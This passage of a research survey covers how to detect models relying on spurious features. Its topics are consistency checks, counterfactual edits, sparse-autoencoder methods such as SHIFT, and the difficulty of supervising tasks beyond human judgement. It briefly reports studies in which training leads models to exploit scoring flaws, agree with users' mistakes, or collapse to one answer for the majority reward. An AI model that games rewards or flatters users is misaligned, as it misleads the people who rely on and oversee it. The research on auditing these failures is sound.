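Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. If it had to trade at these odds, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first party wins, and another 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. A trader who sells it both tickets receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the trader makes at least 20 cents whoever wins.

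Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different market, in which the trader changes the model's probabilities and earns money if the new ones are better. Moving the probability of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader's best choice is to move both probabilities to 50%. Whichever party wins, the profit is

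$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx-0.18+0.22=0.04.$$

If neither party wins, the trader earns more. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the general formula is

$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

The team counts a violation when *V* is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value when two probabilities that should add up to 100% are 50% and 60%. The logarithms make the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% are also off by 10 points, but their *V* is about 0.06.

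### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten relations. The questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the outcomes were known by the time of the study. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

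The next table shows how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive value means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last column, worked out from the formulas, shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass.

| Relation | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles | Always answering 50% passes |
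|---|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* without *A*) | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| P(*A* and *B*) lies within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| All ten relations together | 0.62 | 0.49 | no |

Consistency predicted accuracy moderately well overall, but the strength of the prediction depended heavily on the relation. On the news questions, the three relations that the 50% forecaster fails were the best predictors. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency score was a modestly better predictor than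 MMLU.

More recent models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of next-day stock returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations that were neither impossible nor certain. One model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "either of these", although the first two sum to only 78.33%.

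The measure is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked across all the answers. For the two parties at 60%, it would be 10 cents. Across the 15 models, it ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents. The models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the actual results in training, which could have affected their Brier scores.

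Both studies compare models with one another, and neither shows that a given level of consistency corresponds to a given accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

### What a violation says about features

If a change that should not matter alters a model's answer, the model is sensitive to something that changed. Andrews and Sarkar inserted irrelevant remarks into their questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and changed nothing else, so they could attribute a drop in consistency to the remark. Most of the remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent.

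Other changes affect many things at once. Rotating a chessboard, for example, also rearranges the text that describes it. In Hu and colleagues' study, the models left 1,367 of the rotated positions unscored, 818 of them on the false ground that one side had more than one king. So at least some of the failures came from misreading the notation and had little to do with judging chess.

A violation can also be a false alarm if the relation doesn't hold, since language is ambiguous and a small change of wording can change the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 relations to GPT-4 and two other language models, which violated them in 18% of tests on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that when researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand, about 62% were real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes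 the software behind these tests, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. A tester should therefore examine a sample of violations for each relation before trusting the count.

A model that shows no violations may still be consistently wrong. The rock detector gives the same answer when the tester mirrors a photograph, trims its edges, brightens it or shows it again, because none of these removes the rock. It could pass every such test and still be wrong on half the images from the new site.

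### Whether stronger models leave fewer violations to find

Violations usually become rarer as models improve. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result for Stockfish, another chess program. An early study found clear violations, but a replication with deeper searches found far fewer. The violations in each position disappeared once the search was deep enough.

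The trend is less regular for language models. GPT-4 broke three of the four forecasting relations much less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but did little better on Bayes' rule. In Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, the most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of the newer and more capable Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself more when the questions linked two shares or several days, and almost never when it saw all 14 questions at once.

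More capable models also make a larger share of their mistakes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In two families of models, larger versions made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.88 for one model's inconsistent errors on science questions, but 0.46, no better than guessing, for its self-consistent ones.

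A second model may help detect these errors. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is more encouraging than the overlaps between language models described earlier, but it uses a stricter definition of a shared mistake and comes from a single pair of models.

A low violation rate means less for a strong model than for a weak one. The sample size also limits what a result with no violations can show. If 3,000 independent tests produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% (with 95% confidence), and this limit doesn't cover wrong answers that are consistent with one another.

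### Training a model to pass the checks

Developers can also train models to be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should, because many existing techniques for making models more robust or factual already do this in some form. Such training could mislead an audit, because a model may learn to satisfy the consistency relations without becoming more accurate.

Early attempts to make models more consistent reliably improved only the relations they targeted. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers linked questions, then replaces its answers with the nearest consistent ones. It became more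 consistent on the relations used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Making a model's answers consistent can make some of them less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities to remove contradictions, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on pairs of statements and their negations but fell by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases, where the adjustment sometimes pulled a correct answer towards a wrong one. Training the model to avoid contradictions worked better and made it more accurate on facts than a control model.

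Training on real outcomes doesn't remove every contradiction either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a forecaster on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news. Its forecasts became more accurate and more consistent overall, but its violations of the negation rule grew.

Consistency is most dangerous when it is the only reward in training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. At first, accuracy rose as fast as with rewards based on the correct answers. On the largest set of problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible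 reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar failures in most settings after prolonged training. Rewarding the majority answer worked only for models already specialised in mathematics.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) directly tests how consistency training affects a model's reliance on wrong features. Africa and Mani trained language models to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which a mention of the ambiance went with a rating of 3 or 4, and reversed this link in the test data. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, five of which train the model on answers it has generated or selected itself. Across 173 runs of these five kinds, reliance on the wrong feature fell in 50% and rose or stayed the same in the rest, as one would expect if the training had no effect.

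The other two methods train the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. One compares the model's answers, and it reduced reliance on the cue in 70% of 20 runs. The other compares the network's internal activity, and it reduced reliance in only 30%. Neither result differs clearly from chance.

Africa and Mani also tested consistency training on other planted faults. It usually reduced the tendency to exploit flaws in a scoring system, but it strengthened the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. They suggest that the training suppresses behaviour that varies from one answer to the next and reinforces behaviour that is stable. If so, it would probably reinforce reliance on rock, which would be very stable.

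A team that trains a model on some relations should therefore keep others for the audit. The held-back relations should be of a different kind from those used in training, since a model may satisfy a trained relation on new examples only because it has learned that relation.

### Choosing relations that a wrong feature would break

A relation can expose a wrong feature only if the change alters either the feature or the right answer, but not both. The next table applies this to the coral survey.

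| Relation between right answers | Shape detector | Rock detector |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph and its mirror image have the same answer | obeys | obeys |
| A photograph shows coral exactly when at least one of its quarters does | obeys | obeys |
| The answer stays "coral" after sand drifts over the rock around a coral | obeys | breaks |
| The answer changes to "no coral" after someone removes the coral from a rock | obeys | breaks |

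A model that detects rock instead of coral can satisfy even the second relation, because a photograph shows rock exactly when at least one of its quarters does. The last two relations work because they separate coral from rock. They also require knowledge of the task, since someone has to know that a coral is still there when sand covers the rock around it.

Tian and colleagues applied relations of this kind to photographs of everyday objects. Replacing the background should leave a model's answer the same, and removing the object should change it. They combined the results of 38 such edits into a score for each image. By this score, models relied on something other than the object in over 5.3% of their correct classifications, and in over 8.5% of their correct results on a task that also required locating the object. For some models, the share was as high as 29.1%.

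Replacing the whole background tests rock, sand and water colour together, so the tester doesn't need to name the wrong feature in advance, as they do for the edits in the next section, which target one suspected feature. But someone has to mark where the object is. If nobody can do this on the target images, the tester can use the source images, where the labels are known. This works even if label and background are completely correlated in the source images, because the edits create the missing combinations. The main weakness is that an edited image may look artificial, and the model may be reacting to the edit itself.

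Natural pairs avoid this problem. A survey team could photograph the same marked spot before and after a storm moves the sand, if it knows the coral survived. For written questions, checks that link several different questions are usually harder to pass by accident than checks that reword or negate one question, as the 50% forecaster shows.

Before relying on a set of relations, a tester can check whether any simple wrong rule would satisfy all of them. At the coral site, the rules to check might be "always answer coral", "answer coral whenever there is rock" and "answer coral whenever the water is green". If one of these rules satisfies every relation, the audited model could be following it and still pass, so the set needs another relation that the rule violates.

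## Finding and testing a specific suspected feature

A tester who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can edit that feature in the input and measure how the answers change. The tester can also look inside the network for something that represents the feature and measure its effect on the output. Both methods can work even when the feature is perfectly correlated with the correct answer in the training data.

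### Changing one feature and nothing else

Suppose the coral team suspects that its model relies on the rock in the photographs. The team edits every photograph from the new site, replacing rock with sand and sand with rock, and leaves any coral in place. The rock detector changes its answer on all 1,000 images, while the shape detector doesn't change any of its answers.

As with other consistency checks, the team only needs to know that the edit doesn't change the right answer, not which images show coral. That is often much easier to know than the answer itself. Someone who can't judge whether an advanced research paper is correct can still be sure that listing a more famous university for its author doesn't affect whether it is. If a model rates the paper more favorably after that change, the model relies on the university's name.

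We can also use the edits to measure the label-free term in Tanaka and colleagues' formula, which is the variation in output that the wrong feature causes. If a share *q* of the target images with a given shape show rock, and swapping the background changes the output by *d*, the variation is *q*(1 − *q*)*d*². For the rock detector, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, which gives the 0.25 calculated earlier.

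If changing the suspected feature changes the model's answer, that doesn't show that accuracy has fallen or that the feature is wrong. In the second coral world, the right answer depends on the rock, so swapping the background would change the right answer. The shape detector's outputs would stay the same, and some of them would be wrong.

To check whether the model is reacting to the editing itself, the team can replace the rock with different rock over the same area. If the answers change about as often as in the original test, the editing is the likely cause.

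### Editing with image generators

Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than pasting in a left/right marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, because the edited image has to show the anatomy behind the pacemaker. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to do this. The method adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it step by step while a separate classifier steers the result towards "no pacemaker". A penalty keeps the result close to the original, and an automatically computed mask confines the changes to a small region.

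The method was tested on diagnostic models trained on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease also had the wrong feature. That feature was then added to or removed from balanced test images. The table gives the average absolute change in the predicted probability, in percentage points.

| Diagnosis and wrong feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 36 | 15 | 12 |
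| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler in the picture | 19 | 10 | 9 |

The change grows with the correlation, as it should, but it doesn't fall to zero at 50%, where the feature carries no information about the diagnosis. In the pacemaker case, increases and decreases cancelled out to within 2 points, so the remaining 12 points were mostly noise. A tester should therefore report the average signed change and compare it with the change in a model known not to use the feature.

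It also helps to test both adding and removing the feature, because removal alone can miss most of the effect. With a complete correlation, adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 22 points on average, but removing one lowered it by only 4.

The new images need no diagnosis, but training the steering classifier requires examples with and without a pacemaker. If ill patients have pacemakers more often, the classifier may also learn signs of the disease, and the edits may then remove those too. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier on ill patients only. That is impossible if every ill patient in the dataset has a pacemaker, because the classifier also needs examples without one. Even with the mask, some edits changed more than the intended feature.

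### Letting a language model propose the features

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for suspect features in text classifiers. Two of the program's four main steps depend heavily on source labels.

| Step | What happens | Source labels |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A language model reads training examples and writes possible shortcuts as short yes-or-no programs, such as "the second sentence contains a negation" | Not needed |
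| Filter | Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data | Needed |
| Screen | The program checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the right label is different | Needed, including exceptions to the correlation |
| Edit | A language model removes the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the program measures the change in the classifier's output | Needed only to know which output should fall |

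The edits show which of these correlations the model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the filter, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it had a very strong association with its label (an odds ratio of 10).

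A second language model checked that each edit preserved the meaning. When the team audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label. The other six could cause false alarms, and such errors may be more common on tasks where neither people nor language models can easily tell whether the answer has changed. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

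The screening step would fail if the correlation were complete, because no source example would have the pattern and a different label. An optional part of the filter could also discard the responsible pattern, since it excludes patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a label on the assumption that they define the label. In the coral data, it would treat rock as part of the definition of coral. A team that suspects a complete correlation should skip both steps and test the proposed patterns directly with edits.

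### Comparing the effect of an edit across sites

A model should respond to changes in the intended feature, so a large response alone is no cause for concern. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a score for telling intended and wrong features apart when the data come from several environments, such as hospitals. The tester chooses one environment as a reference. For feature *j* in each other environment *e*, the tester replaces the feature's values with random values from the reference and records the average absolute change in the output, *Cⱼ*(*e*). The normalised sensitivity ratio is the variance of these changes divided by their squared mean:

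$$\mathrm{NSR}_j=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_e\,[C_j(e)]}{\big(\operatorname{Mean}_e\,[C_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

Suppose a linear model gives water colour a weight of 0.2. The colour hardly varies within a site, but the water is 1 unit greener than the reference at one site and 3 units greener at another. The output changes by 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, so the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. A feature with the same distribution everywhere produces the same average change at every site, so its ratio is zero.

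The calculation uses no labels for the right answers. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, for linear models, it separates the two kinds of feature perfectly if the wrong features shift between environments and the intended ones don't. They also describe when it fails:

- With only two environments, there is a single change and therefore no variance.
- If the other environments are equally far from the reference, for instance 1 unit greener and 1 unit less green, the changes are equal and the ratio is zero.
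- If the shifts are small, the ratio falls with their fourth power. Halving a small shift divides it by 16.
- If a feature is half intended and half wrong, the ratio is about one sixteenth of its value for a purely wrong feature.
- If the intended feature shifts too, for example because corals are larger at one site, it also gets a positive ratio and looks like a wrong feature.

In simulations with at least five suitable environments and large enough shifts, the ratio had an AUROC of 1. With three environments and equal distances from the reference, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.58.

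Another limitation is that, for a linear model, the score depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between sites, because the feature's weight cancels out. In the example, a weight of 0.02 would also give a ratio of 0.25. The team presents this as an advantage, since the score can detect a wrong feature with a small weight. But to learn how much the model relies on the feature, a tester has to look at the changes *Cⱼ*(*e*) themselves.

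The results on real data are weak. In a dataset on bicycle rentals, 8 of the 12 features plausibly affect demand directly. The best versions of the method ranked the features by how likely they were to be causes, and on average 75% of the top seven were among those eight. A random ranking would average 67%. For wine quality, the figures were 57% and 55%. The rental data also don't meet the method's main condition, because temperature, which counts as a real influence on rentals, shifted by 6 to 9 °C between the environments.

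### Classifiers that behave identically

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has posed the problem of telling apart two classifiers that give the same output on every available input, when only one of them arrives at its outputs in the intended way. The task is to find out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs.

In the hard version, the tester has only inputs on which the classifiers agree, plus any general data, such as the text used to pretrain a language model. The relaxed version adds unlabelled inputs on which they disagree. For the rock detector and the shape detector, the photographs in the hard version all come from the old site, and the relaxed version adds the 1,000 from the new one. The critics and diversified models described earlier need those extra images. Editing the old photographs can create the missing inputs, but only if someone knows what to edit.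 Otherwise, a tester facing the hard version has to examine how each network computes its answer.

### SHIFT, step by step

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which Marks co-wrote, presents a method for this called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. **Break the activations into interpretable parts.** A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and a single one rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few learned directions *dᵢ*, each with a strength *hᵢ*.
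2. **Find the parts that drive the output.** Setting one strength to zero and rerunning the classifier shows how much that part contributes to the right answers on source data. There are too many parts to test one by one, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients.
3. **Judge each part.** A person reads the passages in which a part is most active, looks at the words it makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
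4. **Remove the irrelevant parts.** The researchers set their strengths to zero, and can then retrain the classifier on the source data to recover lost accuracy.

For the first step, the autoencoder learns to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |h_i|,\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i h_i d_i,$$

where *b* is a constant. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many directions at once. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

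An audit needs only the first three steps. If a person finds that most of the influential parts have nothing to do with the task, the model probably relies on a wrong feature. Removing those parts tests that judgement.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 influential parts. They judged 55 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender. The next table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. An accuracy near 50% on gender means the classifier's output no longer indicates gender.

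| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 parts | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labelled data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced labels without using any such labels. The autoencoder was essential because hardly any of the network's individual neurons were interpretable. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy at predicting profession reached only 75.5%.

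### Whether the interpretations used extra information

The test may have been closer to the relaxed version than to the hard one. The researchers interpreted the parts by looking at passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. Those passages could have shown them that a part responds to gender and not to profession.

Marks disagrees and expects the training biographies alone would have been enough. A part that is active only on words such as "she" is recognisable even if every woman in the data is a nurse. Those biographies can't rule out that the part responds to "she" only when the person is a nurse, but that would be a strange thing for a network to learn. Marks concedes that such alternatives may be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

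The reply is plausible for text, because "she" and "nurse" are separate words and a part can be active on one and not the other. Looking at whole coral photographs wouldn't help, since the ones that activate a "rock" part would all show coral. The team would have to see where in each photograph the part is active, but even this might not separate features that occupy the same place, such as a coral's colour and shape.

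The third step is a more serious obstacle for judgements beyond human ability. One classifier might label statements by whether they are true, and another by whether clever people would believe them. Marks expects SHIFT to fail here, because telling a part that represents "true" from one that represents "convincing to experts" may be as hard as judging the statements. The method is more promising if the faulty model has to represent something obviously suspicious. In a task like the diamond vault described earlier, a detector that relies on the measurements has to represent the sensors, and a person could recognise that representation without knowing whether the diamond is there.

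### Tests of sparse autoencoders since SHIFT

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. The program trains a biased classifier, removes the autoencoder parts most associated with the wrong feature, and measures how much accuracy on the intended feature improves. Because the program is given the wrong feature in advance, the score measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates that feature, not whether a person would have discovered it.

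Even for that narrower purpose, the score is unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked four autoencoders and found that their scores could fall during training. Two of the four scores fell at a common setting that removes ten parts. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders that had recovered those features better got lower scores when the program removed many parts. A high score is therefore not good evidence that an autoencoder will work for SHIFT, although these results don't refute the biography experiment.

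A part can also have gaps that a person is unlikely to notice. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a part for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other parts have absorbed them. If a part for "female" had similar gaps, removing it would leave some of the gender information in place.

### Explanations and unknown wrong features

Older explanation methods do poorly when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data with planted wrong features, including a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the planted feature moved more than 85% of other images into the associated class, and as normal if no planted feature moved more than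 10%.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps, like Grad-CAM, highlight influential parts of an image. Concept methods measure how strongly the output depends on a property the user names. Training-point rankings list the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag both in faulty models and in models that did not rely on it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and from 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. The concept method gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes only when the user had named them, and it missed the blurred background even when the user had named it.

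In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible wrong features, the median fell to 2 with the concept method and stayed at 3 with the other two.

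*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) has a more optimistic title, which states that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown wrong features. The paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

### Searching through thousands of concepts

The concept method failed partly because users had to guess the right concept. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by testing the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. They study models that take both images and text as input.

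The method needs only unlabelled images. A separate model scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the audited model's activations that best predicts that word's scores. The gradient of the output along that direction shows whether strengthening the concept would make an answer such as "malignant" more likely. The researchers correct strictly for testing so many words, then examine the top concepts and confirm them with edits.

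The concepts that influenced one model's judgments of whether skin lesions were malignant included "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple rash. The images that activated these concepts most showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding ink dots to generated pictures of skin confirmed that the ink affected the model's output. When the prompt included worked examples, the ink still affected the output for darker skin but no longer for lighter skin, so an audit result can depend on the prompt. Another model gave lower probabilities of malignancy on faces and scalps than on plain skin. On chest X-rays, a concept called "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

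Janizek and colleagues also tested the method on artificial images in which one feature's correlation with the label was reversed after training. It correctly identified the direction of that feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates concepts with outputs. This matters for an audit because correlations in the target data can differ from those the model learned. But the method failed on features involving an object's position in the image. It also needs the model's gradients, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models. The confirmed findings come from small open models.

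*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a program that looks for shortcuts without access to the network's internals. The program silences short segments of a recording to find those that most affect the output. Six audio-language models describe these segments, and a language model summarises the descriptions into recurring concepts. The program keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

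They tested this on classifiers trained on data in which two sounds were completely correlated. In one dataset, every recording of applause also contained laughter, and no other recording did. Four of five such classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The program clearly exposed three of these four shortcuts, naming laughter, male speech and speaking. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". It named none of these sounds for classifiers trained without the correlation.

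This worked without recordings that contained only one of the two sounds, probably because laughter and applause can occur at different moments within a recording, much as "she" and "nurse" are different words. The descriptions still need checking, because the program also reported "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog.

Some methods look for a wrong feature in the activations without naming it. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for what examples from different classes have in common when the model gives them all the same answer. This requires labelled examples that the model gets wrong, but the rock detector makes no mistakes on the source data.

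### Features that nobody proposes

These methods can find only features that a person or a program has proposed. An edit tests only what the tester thought to change. UNMASK can propose only patterns that fit into a short program, which excludes most differences of topic or style. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's first two steps to data recording which answers people prefer, none of the 95 candidates survived in one category. They could not tell whether that category had no shortcuts or had some that their programs couldn't express.

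A list of 20,000 words is much broader, but it still covers only features that have a word and that a second model can recognise in an image. Sparse autoencoders split activations into parts without needing words, but they leave some of the activations unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, discarding the unexplained remainder in the network's main pathway severely disrupted the model, so the remainder contained information the model needed, and it could also contain a wrong feature.

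Suppose the coral team photographed coral with an old camera that left a faint grain in its pictures, and bare sand with a newer one. A model that relies on the grain would pass every test that edits the rock, sand or water colour, as long as the edits preserved the grain. Nobody looking at the photographs would notice the grain, and the word list might have no good name for it. The disputed images from a critic or a set of diversified models could provide a clue, but only if one of those models had learned to use something other than the grain.

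## Getting reliable answers from a model on tasks people cannot judge

The faint grain in the coral photographs is hard to find because nobody would think of it. On tasks beyond human ability, one likely wrong feature is what a knowledgeable person would say. This feature is easy to name but hard to test, because a tester can't vary it separately from the truth without knowing where people go wrong.

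### When human judgement becomes the wrong feature

Suppose three specialists label 1,000 research papers as sound or unsound, and a model learns from the majority label. If each specialist errs independently on 10% of the papers, the majority is wrong on only about 2.8%, and adding more specialists would lower this further. Now suppose instead that the only errors are on 100 papers with a subtle flaw that every specialist misses. The majority is wrong on all 100, however many specialists vote. A model that detects the flaw would score 90% against these labels, and one that predicts what specialists would say would score 100%, so training and testing on the labels both favour the model that repeats the specialists' mistakes.

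In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" to mean tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn that training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

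Experts also make mistakes on tasks with definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from specialists in each area. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't match these solutions, and the team first counted them as errors. The specialists then found subtle mistakes in their own work, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Training a model on the original solutions would have penalised it for giving these correct answers.

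Published benchmarks have similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 152 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on three benchmarks drawn from public exercises. The physicists attributed only four to the model. Many of the others had trivial causes, such as a grading program that gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference solution used the equivalent √6*P*/18. But on one benchmark, 18 of the 22 apparent errors came from a defective question or reference solution.

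The physicists could settle these disputes by redoing the calculations. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, which have no reference solutions. According to the paper, the evaluators may make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

### Training on easy cases

One remedy is easy-to-hard generalization, which takes three steps:

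1. Collect cases that are easy enough for people to label reliably.
2. Train the model on these labels, or train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.
3. Apply the result to the hard cases, and hope that it has learned to identify what is true.

The difficulty is that people can reliably label only the easy cases, where their judgement matches the truth. "True" and "what a specialist would say" are therefore completely correlated in the training data, like coral and rock in the seabed photographs. Bowkis and colleagues add that a team using this approach has to predict how the training will carry over to the hard task, because it can't measure performance there.

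Researchers can study the simpler question of whether training on easy problems helps a model solve hard problems whose answers are known. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 2024 study found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data, but others found that hard data worked best.

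Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The team sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning.

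*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for problems that can be represented as graphs. Models trained on small graphs improved on larger ones with every training method except plain fine-tuning. A form of reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, so the two results may be compatible.

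They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to how difficult a task is for language models. Cases that people find easy may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will do on cases that are harder for it. Both studies scored the models against known answers, so neither shows what a model learns when human judgement differs from the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

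The second remedy, unsupervised elicitation, uses no labels at all. It assumes that a pretrained language model already represents whether statements are true, and looks for that representation by its structure. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which applies a consistency check to the activations instead of the answers:

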